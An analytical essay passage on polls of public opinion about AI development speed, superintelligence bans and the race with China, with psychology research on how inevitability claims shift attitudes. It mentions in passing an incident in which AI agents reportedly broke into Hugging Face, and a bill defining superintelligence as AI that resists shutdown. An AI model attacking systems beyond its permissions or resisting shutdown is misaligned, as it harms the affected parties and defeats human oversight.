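That September, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked Americans how fast AI is developing, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers a poll from the same month on whether to slow AI or stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose among four options for what American AI companies should do.

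Few pollsters have asked about superintelligence itself. The Future of Life Institute ran a survey alongside its petition in October 2025. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about the Sanders and Casar bill to outlaw superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

Pew Research Center (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026) and RAND (*Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025) asked how important American leadership in AI is without mentioning what might be given up for it.

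Other pollsters made people choose between caution and a lead over other countries. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll, and *Poll* (Blaze Media, 2026) reports a Politico survey. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a survey by Swartz's own firm, Change Research. In 2024, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that wants slower development, shared its results with TIME. The same year, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked people about limits on AI before and after raising the subject of China.

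An asterisk in the table marks a sponsor with a cause of its own.

| Sponsor | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press and NORC | Sept 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| CBS News | 16–18 Sept 2026 | 2,051 adults | Should AI development slow down or stop? | Slow down, but not stop |
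| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 Sept 2026 | US adults | Which of four options comes closest to your view? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| Future of Life Institute* | Autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until proven safe, or never |
| Data for Progress* | Sept 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
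| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| RAND | Spring 2025 | 2,000 adults | How important is US world leadership in AI, from 0 to 10? | 37% gave it 10, 72% gave it 6 or more |
| Fox News | 12–15 Dec 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |
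| Reuters and Ipsos | To 20 Sept 2026 | 1,277 adults | Which matters more, safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the rest of the world? | 73% safe, 23% ahead |
| Politico | 13–15 Sept 2026 | 2,064 adults | Is it acceptable to slow down, and potentially fall behind, to reduce the risk? | 48% for slowing, 31% for carrying on, 22% don't know |
| Change Research | 3–7 April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority for stricter rules |
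| AI Policy Institute* | June 2024 | 1,040 people | A "careful controlled approach", or "as fast as possible to be the first country"? | 75% of each party for care |
| America's New Majority Project* | 2024 | US voters | Limit rapid AI development or allow it, before and after considering a Chinese lead? | Limit: 66%, then 50%. Allow: 19%, then 33% |

### The pace of AI

Few people think AI is developing too slowly. In February 2% said so, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), and in September 8% did in the Associated Press poll. The share who said AI was moving too fast was almost the same in both polls, at 63% in February and 64% in September. But 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while the three answers in the September poll add up to 99%. Among people who gave Pew an opinion, three quarters thought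 AI was advancing too quickly. So concern may have eased by September, or people who were unsure may have chosen "about right".

The parties may have moved apart over the summer. Around the start of June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In the September poll, about three quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said the same. Trump was arguing against a slowdown that month, and some of his voters may have followed him. The wider gap could also come from differences in the two pollsters' methods rather than a change in opinion.

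CBS News found that Americans want AI to slow down but not to stop. Stopping got more support in the Quinnipiac poll, where 30% chose it, presumably because that option was only a pause until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety.

Several pollsters have asked whether people want safer AI even if progress is slower. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. In the Axios Harris poll of 2025, 77% wanted businesses to get AI right even if it took longer, and 23% preferred speed despite the errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). But slower progress is no sacrifice for people who already think AI is moving too fast, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would give up for safety.

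Support also depends on the kind of rule. Demand Progress's *Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules* (2025) reports that 57% of people in a poll for the advocacy group wanted more government oversight of AI companies even if it slowed progress. That is 29 points below the figure for independent standards. The polls were a year apart and used different samples, but many Americans distrust the government's handling of AI, so "independent" may have sounded better to them.

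### Superintelligence itself

The Data for Progress question comes closest to asking whether people would refuse superintelligence. Common Dreams reports that 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported the bill to ban it permanently. The bill would also pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

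The question combined two measures, so a voter who liked the pause but not the permanent ban had to give one answer to both. The bill also defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognition and resists attempts to shut it down. Companies would accept only the first half of that definition, and many people who would welcome a highly intelligent AI would object to one that resists being shut down. The reported question also didn't mention falling behind China. A majority this large, including most Republicans, would probably remain after some rewording, but the 68% is better read as support for that bill than as opposition to any AI smarter than people.

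The Future of Life Institute's 64% includes both people who want proof of safety first and people who never want superhuman AI. The two groups agree for now, but would disagree if somebody offered convincing proof. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The institute organised the petition, so it had an interest in the result, although the polls on pace also found very few people who want faster development.

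### Leadership without a price

Pew found that 43% of Americans consider leadership in AI extremely or very important, and RAND found that 72% rate its importance at 6 or more out of 10. The figures differ mostly because the two organisations grouped answers differently. Pew's figure rises to 77% if it includes people who said leadership was "somewhat" important, and RAND's falls to about 45% if it includes only people who gave a 9 or a 10. In both surveys, taken a year apart, nearly half of respondents feel strongly about American leadership and another third or so mildly favour it.

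RAND goes further and concludes that Americans see winning the race as a top national priority. But its respondents rated leadership by itself, so their ratings don't show how it ranks against other goals. When the Associated Press asked about several goals for government policy on AI, about 8 in 10 people called human control extremely or very important, and roughly as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China, which ranked last among the reported goals.

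Support for American leadership in AI also varies by group. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats called it extremely or very important, as did 56% of people aged 65 and over and 26% of those under 30. RAND found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about a Chinese lead. It infers that these people are interested in the opportunities AI offers, and that worry about China comes from people's general view of the country.

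Many Americans think the United States has already lost its lead. In the Pew survey, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third were not sure. Most estimates put Chinese models six or seven months behind. Believing that China is ahead could make people more eager to hurry, or make them feel they have little left to lose by slowing down, so it is hard to predict how this belief affects their views on a slowdown.

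### When a question names the price

The Fox News and Reuters questions both mention international competition, and large majorities chose caution in both. But neither question included the premise that the United States would lose its lead by being cautious, so someone who believes that America can be careful and still win could choose the cautious option.

In the same month as the Reuters poll, Politico asked about slowing down and potentially falling behind as a result, and only 48% were in favor. Another 22% said they didn't know, which explains part of the difference from the 8 in 10 in the Fox News poll. Among people who took a side, about 61% were for slowing, still well short of the Fox News figure. Trump's voters were almost evenly divided, with 44% for slowing and 40% for carrying on, while 58% of Democratic voters were for slowing and 28% against.

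News outlets then framed the answers differently. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's conclusion that Americans are split on whether to risk falling behind, even though 63% see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Blaze Media, apparently reporting on the same question, described it as one about pausing AI, left out the risk of falling behind, and wrote that Americans were "on board" with the slowdown that Amodei, Altman and Musk had endorsed.

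Swartz reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even when Change Research mentioned the risk of losing the lead to China. He does not say how large the majority was, and 51% would be a very different result from 70%. The question was also about rules, which people may find easier to accept than a slowdown.

The clearest case of people changing their answers comes from a survey by America's New Majority Project. At first, 66% preferred to limit rapid AI development and 19% preferred to allow it. After they had considered the threat of a Chinese lead, the figures were 50% and 33%. The same survey found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement on limiting AI. People asked the same question twice can guess which way the pollster expects them to move, and some will repeat their first answer to seem consistent, so measuring the effect of the argument properly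 takes a randomised experiment.

The second set of answers, 50% to 33%, is close to Politico's 48% to 31% two years later. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests a rough rule. Three quarters of the public or more favor caution when a question mentions a race, but about half do when it says that caution could lose the race. Even then, no more than a third favor speed.

### Wanting both

People can support both American leadership and caution. If the Pew and Reuters samples represent the same public, 43% of Americans consider leadership extremely or very important and 73% put safe development ahead of it. These shares add up to 116%, so at least 16% must hold both views. The true overlap is probably larger.

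Swartz reports more direct evidence from a March 2025 Change Research survey, in which a majority of registered voters wanted to maintain America's lead and slow China's AI development. A majority also wanted stricter rules at home, even if these made American companies less competitive. Similarly, the CBS News respondents wanted AI to slow down, yet most said the United States must develop it faster than China.

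These voters could get everything they asked for if China slowed down too, or if chip controls held it back. Amodei's plan relies on both, and it comes closer to their wishes than an unconditional pause or Trump's refusal to slow down. But these voters did not have to say what should happen if China carried on regardless. Politico asked people to make that choice, and more than a fifth of respondents couldn't.

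### Who paid for the question?

In 2023, 72% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that they wanted to slow AI down and 8% that they wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Three years later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, 55% of respondents told Reuters and Ipsos that a slowdown would be good and 13% that it would be bad, The Straits Times reported. Support for a slowdown was lower in the later poll, though such an attack might be expected to raise it. The institute's wording may have drawn more people towards caution, and nearly a third of the Reuters respondents took no side, which also lowered the Reuters figure.

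The institute's 2024 question is easier to judge because TIME quotes it. Respondents chose between a careful approach, described as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and going as fast as possible to be first. The wording seems to favor caution, but it probably did not create the majority, because Fox News, which does not campaign for slower AI, found even more support for care a year and a half later.

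In March, Jones (2026) reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* on a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of actors, musicians and writers who want protection for their work. Guardrails and copyright protection had broader support than the belief that America should lead China in technology. But comparing support for separate statements doesn't show which people would choose if they could have only one, and many respondents presumably agreed with both.

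Sponsors also decide which results to publish. A group can leave an awkward answer out of its press release, and the public never learns of it. Researchers writing for Brookings built a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies of public opinion on AI, enough for a campaigner to find a figure that supports almost any position. A result from a sponsor with a stake in the issue deserves more trust when polls by organisations with different interests find the same thing, as they do for the preference for caution.

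### Do people expect the benefits?

Americans accept part of the abundance claim. CBS News found them optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs. Most told Pew Research Center (2025) that they were open to AI's help with everyday tasks. They were more comfortable with AI developing new medicines than advising people on religion or matchmaking. Many opponents of superintelligence also support such uses of AI as a tool.

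People are more doubtful about what AI will do for them personally. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. In the Reuters poll, only 11% called AI's effect on society positive, but half gave no opinion and 39% called it negative. Balara reports that 20% of voters expected AI to reduce income inequality over five years and 44% expected it to increase inequality, and a promise of enormous wealth will not reassure people who expect others to receive it.

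The public also suspects the companies' motives. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), large majorities said that AI companies promote the technology to gain power and to replace workers. Smaller majorities said the companies also want scientific and medical advances, as their leaders claim. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

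### Opinion outside the United States

Public First, a London consultancy with no connection to the American political network of the same name, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a report published in June 2026. In 11 of the countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. China was not one of the 15 countries (GZERO Media, 2026), so the result does not come from people in China rating their own country.

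*China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (South China Morning Post, 2026) reports that more than 90% of respondents believed AI would transform the world. This is weak evidence that they accept the inevitability claim, since electricity also transformed the world and governments still decided who could sell it and on what terms. Just over a third of respondents ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security.

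*People around the world see a winner on AI*, an article on the survey's findings, suggests that the United States may lack a "unified public appetite to charge ahead". It also quotes David Sacks warning that an approval process like the one for new drugs could make the United States lose the race. Sacks wants the public behind the race, but a majority want independent safety standards, which are close to what he warns against.

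People in poorer countries expect more from AI. In an international survey reported in Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, half of respondents in emerging economies thought the benefits outweighed the risks. In advanced economies 38% thought so, 37% thought the risks were greater and 25% thought the two balanced. Emerging economies may have more to gain, as Amodei's forecasts for medicine suggest, and more people there report that AI has already helped them.

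Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products grew between 2022 and 2025 in many of 30 countries. Yet Ipsos (2026), whose surveys supplied those figures, finds that attitudes have changed little since a sudden shift around the launch of ChatGPT. In its latest survey, of 32 countries, people under 35 were the most likely to be nervous about AI (52%) and the most likely to be excited about it (56%). Some must therefore feel both, which a poll that made them choose one would miss.

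American calls to win the AI race may mean little to people in other countries. In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a survey of 25 countries, more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China.

### Do people think anyone can stop it?

Pollsters have mostly asked people what should happen to AI, and seldom whether they think anyone could make it happen. Most Americans told Pew Research Center that they wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, but that question was about everyday uses of AI, not whether a country could refuse superintelligence.

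Americans have little confidence in the institutions that might act on AI. A Pew report from June 2026 found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59% had little or none that companies would develop it responsibly, according to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*. About 4 in 10 told the Associated Press that they trusted neither party on AI. Voters in the Fox News poll were split over who should oversee it, with 28% choosing the industry itself, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

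Some of the people the Associated Press interviewed sounded resigned. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," said Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who worries about losing his job to self-driving lorries. Kelly Opp, a Republican in Albuquerque, thought that AI "progresses fast on its own" once it gets started, and the speed didn't bother her. Two interviews can't show how many people see AI as something that moves by itself. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, rejected that view and objected to the idea that Americans must do whatever China does.

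Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, told TIME in 2024 that, judging by his polling, "stopping AI development is not seen as an option". If so, many people who now say "slow down, but don't stop" may be choosing the most they think they can get. Others may give the same answer because they want the new medicines and don't want to stop. Only the first group might change their answer if they believed that stopping was possible.

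## Do these claims change people's minds?

Polls measure what people think but not whether the industry's claims changed their minds. A majority in favor of slower AI development could mean that the claims persuaded no one, or that the majority would have been larger without them.

To measure the effect of a message, researchers divide people into groups at random, show the message to only one group, and ask everyone the same questions afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, political party and earlier worries about AI. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the message caused the difference.

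The before-and-after survey by America's New Majority Project had no such comparison group. Neither did *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March. People who choose to attend a talk about AI risk may also be unusually ready to agree with the speaker.

Experiments need to be large to measure small shifts in opinion. If two groups of 1,000 people are each split evenly on a question, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 4.4 percentage points. A message that moved opinion by two or three points could decide a close vote, but an experiment with groups of 1,000 would probably not detect it.

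### How people judge what they expect

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, tested whether people like an outcome more as it becomes more likely. In the week before the 2000 presidential election, they surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping mall and Stanford University. Each person read one of five expert forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, and then rated how desirable each man's presidency would be.

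Republicans liked both Bush and Gore more when the candidate seemed likely to win. Democrats also liked Gore more when he seemed likely to win. Their ratings of Bush rose only slightly with his odds, and that increase could be due to chance. Independents and undecided voters did not change their ratings. People may have taken the forecasts as a sign of each man's popularity and followed the crowd, so the researchers ran a second study that left popularity out.

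In one study, 203 Stanford students read that tuition had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of rising or falling over three years, by a very large or a small amount. They disliked a large rise less when it was more likely, and liked a large cut less when it was unlikely. Probability did not affect their ratings of small changes. Students still always preferred cuts to rises.

Kay and colleagues report that an earlier study, McGuire and McGuire (1991), found no evidence that people adjust their wishes to what they expect. They suggest that the events in that study, such as more expensive tickets for sports matches, mattered too little to the students. The tuition study supports this explanation, since only the large changes had an effect.

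### Certain and uncertain restrictions

People sometimes want a freedom more when they are about to lose it, which psychologists call reactance. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* that people accept a restriction if it is certain and resist it if it is not.

Researchers asked 76 undergraduates to read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it would do so only if officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Students told the change was certain viewed it more favourably than the control group did, while those told it was only probable viewed it less favourably. The standardised effects were 0.41 and −0.40 among frequent drivers, and close to zero among students who seldom drove.

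The second study tested how 258 Americans reacted to a ban on using a phone while driving. When the ban was certain, people said that using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them. When there was even a small chance that officials would reject the ban, they said that phone use mattered more. People who read about the same ban in India showed neither reaction. This suggests that people weren't simply assuming that a law nobody opposes must be a good one, since they should then have thought the same about the Indian law.

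Both studies were small, with about 25 people per group in the first and 32 in the second, and several results only just reached statistical significance. Effects in such small studies often shrink when researchers repeat the work with more people, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size.

Later work suggests that attention also matters. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013) found in *Response to restrictive policies* that people reacted favourably to a restrictive policy when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare.

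Attitudes can also shift when an expected change arrives. Kristin Laurin reported three field studies in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), one of them preregistered. San Franciscans viewed a ban on plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than just before. Ontarians' attitudes to a smoking ban and Americans' attitudes to Donald Trump's presidency shifted the same way. People already knew each change was coming, so learning about it could not explain the shift. But researchers could not randomly assign who experienced each change, and news coverage may have changed in the same week. The shift is also not universal. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after *Roe v. Wade*, but that attitudes moved less after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage.

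### What the inevitability claim should do

If these findings apply to AI, people who are certain that superintelligence is coming should object to it less, and people who hear that it is inevitable but aren't convinced should object more. Both reactions should be strongest among people who care about the subject and weaker among those who rarely think about AI, as they were among students who seldom drove.

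The studies suggest different reactions among people who think superintelligence is probable but not certain. Kay's students minded a large tuition rise less when its probability was 80% than when it was 20%, but Laurin's participants resisted a ban that was very likely to pass. This may be because a ban takes away a freedom, while a tuition rise is only unwelcome. People could see superintelligence either way, depending on whether they think mostly about losing control or about a changing economy. So it is hard to predict how Amodei's phrase "probably inevitable" would affect a reader who takes "probably" seriously.

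Altman's wording, "the takeoff has started", fits Laurin's field studies better because it presents superintelligence as already under way, and people in those studies approved of changes more once the changes had taken effect. But the San Franciscans could see that the bottles were gone, and readers who notice no takeoff may not respond the same way.

Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an average. Suppose a third of readers believe the claim and move 0.6 points towards accepting superintelligence on a seven-point scale, while the other two thirds doubt it and move 0.3 points the other way. The average stays the same even though every reader's opinion has changed. To detect this, researchers would have to ask people whether they believed the message.

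Neither theory covers well the possibility that a person might go on disliking superintelligence but stop supporting a ban because a ban seems pointless. Questions about whether superintelligence is desirable would not detect this change, and questions about whether to prohibit it would make the change look like approval.

Laurin and colleagues also warn that people may find some restrictions too sudden or abhorrent to accept, even when the restrictions are certain. Their example is a government announcing that it will arrange all marriages. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone would presumably find it too abhorrent to accept as well.

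### Messages about benefits and dangers

Researchers have run several experiments on how messages about AI's benefits and dangers affect opinion. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a message that AI helps the environment, a message that it harms the environment, or no message. They measured beliefs and support for regulation on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each message group differed from the group that read no message. An asterisk marks a difference that chance could easily explain.

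| Question | After the positive message | After the negative message |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI be good for humanity? | +1.8* | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental rules? | −4.2* | +5.4 |
| Should the government subsidise AI-run heating and cooling? | +15.4 | −6.3 |

The positive message made people much more optimistic about what it described but hardly changed their views about AI and humanity. Brodeur and colleagues write in their summary that it lowered support for regulation, but the overall drop of 4.2 points was not statistically significant at the usual level. Only the version attributed to a journalist had a significant effect, lowering support by 6 points.

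The positive message raised support for public funding more than it lowered support for regulation. If promises of abundance work the same way, they would help companies more in seeking subsidies than in avoiding regulation. That is far from certain, since the positive message was mostly about energy use in buildings, and the promise of a cure for cancer may move people more.

Warnings about catastrophe also have modest effects. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25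 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about nearer problems such as misinformation and job losses. The main article doesn't report the effects of the headlines about benefits, but it says people rated benefits as likelier than existential disasters.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. In every demographic group, threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk had the least. This ranking does not show how much even the best message changes opinion. Marketing agencies used similar worries about jobs and children's data in the script they offered influencers in 2026, but blamed China for them.

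The Brodeur and Hoes experiments measured people's responses in the same survey that showed them the message, so they do not show whether the effects lasted a week, let alone until an election. Changes in attitude may also be a poor guide to what people will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade 14,779 people on various issues, and measured both their attitudes and whether they signed real petitions or gave money to charity. The models changed both attitudes and behaviour, but the effects on one did not predict the effects on the other.

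### Messages about China

The most direct randomised test of the China-race claim predates ChatGPT. For GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), Americans read one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a National Security Council official and argued that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the risk that an arms race would lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

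Neither the article about staying ahead of China nor the one quoting Hawking changed opinion much. The article quoting Musk lowered agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%, according to GovAI. However, everyone in the study, including people who read no article, had first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". The experiment therefore could not measure the effect of hearing about the race, only what each article added to it.

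The questions also concerned military investment and cooperation with China, not safety rules for AI companies. Many people wanted both investment and cooperation, and support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (correlation −0.05). This fits the later polls in which people wanted both American leadership and caution.

GovAI also asked each person to rate AI research in either China or the United States, chosen at random. About 52% called China's above average or the best in the world, and 46% said the same of America's. Many Americans evidently already considered China strong in AI before the industry's recent campaigns, so a new warning would be less likely to alarm them. GovAI proposed testing whether accurate information about the two countries' abilities changes opinion. That test would be worth running now, because so many Americans wrongly believe that China is ahead.

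Another useful experiment would tell Americans what people in China think about regulating AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found support for regulation highest in China, Britain and the United States. The study also included a conjoint experiment, in which people judge proposals whose features vary at random. That experiment shows which kinds of rules people prefer, but not whether a warning about China would turn them against rules in general.

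### The experiment that is missing

No experiment appears to have isolated the effect of the inevitability claim. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) comes closest to offering practical advice, encouraging campaigners to move away from stories about corporate interests and "inevitable harms". The institute tested its messages on 7,867 American adults, with a control group that read nothing. All of those messages concerned how AI works and the bias in it, so the experiments did not test the advice about inevitability, though it may be sound.

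An experiment to test whether the inevitability claim changes people's minds would need at least three groups. One would read a neutral description of superintelligence, another would read that somebody will build it whatever anyone decides, and a third would read that somebody will probably build it but that governments could still prevent this. The texts should have the same length and speaker. None should mention medicine or China, because the industry's essays mix those claims with inevitability, and a reader's reaction could come from any of them.

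The researchers should ask people beforehand how much they care about AI. Afterwards, they should ask how likely people think superintelligence is, whether they want it, whether they support a prohibition and whether they think one would work. The question about likelihood is essential because people don't simply adopt the probabilities they read. When Kay and colleagues checked this with a separate group of students, raising the stated chance of a tuition change from 20% to 50% moved the students' own estimates only from 4.3 to 4.6 on a nine-point scale. Raising it to 80% moved them to 6.0.

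It would also help to include a message expected to change people's views. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave some participants a packet of "Doomsday" articles to check that one reading session could change views. Without such a check, finding no effect could mean either that the inevitability claim doesn't change views or that the experiment was too weak to detect a change.

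A study with about 4,400 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a three-percentage-point effect on a yes-or-no question. Three groups would need about 13,000 people, fewer than Hackenburg and colleagues recruited. The study could also test behaviour by offering participants a real petition to sign, and ask the same questions a month later to see whether any change had lasted.

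### Opinion during the campaigns

Opinion seems to have moved little while the campaigns were running, though this is weaker evidence than such an experiment would provide. The Change Research surveys that Swartz describes found majorities for stricter rules before and after Leading the Future's launch. In the later survey, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead to China. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was also almost the same in February and September 2026.

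None of this shows that the campaigns failed. The rogue agents' attack on Hugging Face in July could have raised support for caution by five points while advertising lowered it by five, and the polls would have shown no change. Leading the Future and Public First also pushed in opposite directions, and they spent much of their money on a few primaries. If an advertisement moved opinion by ten points among 5% of voters, a national poll would shift by half a point, too small a change to notice.

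A change in the polls would not prove that a campaign had worked, either. The apparent fall in Republican concern about the pace of AI over the summer of 2026 may reflect Trump's arguments or only a difference between pollsters. A better test would be to show his remarks to a random half of a sample of Republicans and compare their views with those of the other half. The political networks could measure their influence by choosing at random which towns see an advertisement first, then polling all the towns before the rest see it.

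## Do these claims take the decision away from the public?

Messages can affect who makes a decision even if they change few minds. If officials accept that superintelligence is inevitable, or that China will build it first, most voters' wish to slow AI down may matter little. Some critics therefore accuse the industry of settling the question before the public has had a say.

In November 2026 Amodei wrote that his essays had constantly stressed the need for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that any such process would start by deciding whether to build the technology at all, and that Amodei had made that decision for everyone else. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) likewise accuses the companies of acting without the people's consent.

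Amodei partly agrees. When Anderson Cooper of CBS News told him that nobody had voted for such a massive change, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered "no one", according to Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026).

### The charge as an argument

Suppose a water company wants to flood a valley and asks the residents for their consent. They have no real choice if the water is already rising, if they wrongly believe that it is, or if the company can ignore their answer.

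Critics argue that the inevitability claim makes refusing superintelligence seem impossible, the China-race claim makes it seem futile, and the abundance claim makes it seem cruel. No law requires developers to ask the public or follow its answer. The critics conclude that any consultation about how to use superintelligence would come after the main decision, whether to build it, had been made.

The conditions are reasonable, but the argument has gaps. If superintelligence really were inevitable, the people saying so would be reporting that there is no choice, as a doctor reports that a disease is incurable. The charge that they take the decision away from the public therefore depends on the inevitability claim being false or unproven. It is at least unproven, because a few companies and chip suppliers control so much of the work that governments could probably delay it.

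People can also have a real choice when refusing would harm them. The valley's residents can say no even if that means a water shortage next summer, and they need to know about the shortage to choose well. Promises of cures and warnings about China also concern what the public might lose by refusing, and they undermine its choice only if the speaker exaggerates that loss or hides how uncertain it is.

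Finally, telling people that they can't refuse does not by itself stop them from refusing. Somebody has to act on the claim. The public could give up, agree because refusing looks ruinous, or leave the decision to companies that seem indispensable. Officials could also act on the claims whatever voters think.

### Does the public give up?

O'Sullivan's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025) uses the phrase "learned helplessness" for a sense that citizens cannot shape technology and must entrust it to visionary engineers. It argues that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. *The inevitability fetish*, by jodi7768, points out that the inevitability claim can discourage opponents, who hear that resistance is pointless, while encouraging investors, who hear that the product is real and worth the risk.

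There is little evidence that the public has given up on stopping superintelligence. Pollsters seldom ask whether anyone could stop it, and no experiment appears to have isolated the effect of hearing that nobody can. In September 2026, about two thirds of likely voters supported a bill to ban it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable might still support a ban in a poll, but resignation doesn't seem to have made people indifferent.

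Psychologists used the term "learned helplessness" for animals that received electric shocks they could not escape and later failed to escape when they could. If Americans feel powerless over AI, they may also have learned it from experience, more from years without a broad federal law on AI safety than from any essay. The Minnesota truck driver who told the Associated Press that he had no way to control AI was probably right about his own influence.

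### Does refusal look ruinous?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers. He also called building it too fast reckless, and said Anthropic had looked for a middle way. He gives readers fair warning about speed, but the only options he treats as acceptable involve building AI.

Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, argues that people who want maximum speed know that "delay is murder" is a losing political argument and now warn about China instead. Hyams used to run the job site Indeed and sits on the board of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports AI safeguards. His chronology is too simple, because Zuckerberg was warning senators about Chinese competition five years before Andreessen equated delay with murder. But the emphasis may well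 have changed, since the script that marketing agencies offered influencers in 2026 was about China and did not mention cures.

Polls suggest that the warning works to some extent, since support for caution falls when a question says that caution could make the United States lose its lead. That alone doesn't show manipulation, because people who are choosing freely should take this risk into account. But they seldom hear how much of the lead would be lost. A modest American slowdown would probably use up only part of it, but a voter who hears only that America might "fall behind" cannot tell whether that means a smaller lead or a lost race.

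Even if China is a dangerous rival, that doesn't settle who should control the technology. Hyams points out that when the Soviet Union got the bomb, the United States did not respond by paying private companies to build their own weapons and removing all regulation. Someone who takes the race with China seriously could reasonably want the government to take charge of frontier AI, but companies that cite China rarely ask for this.

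### Are the companies indispensable?

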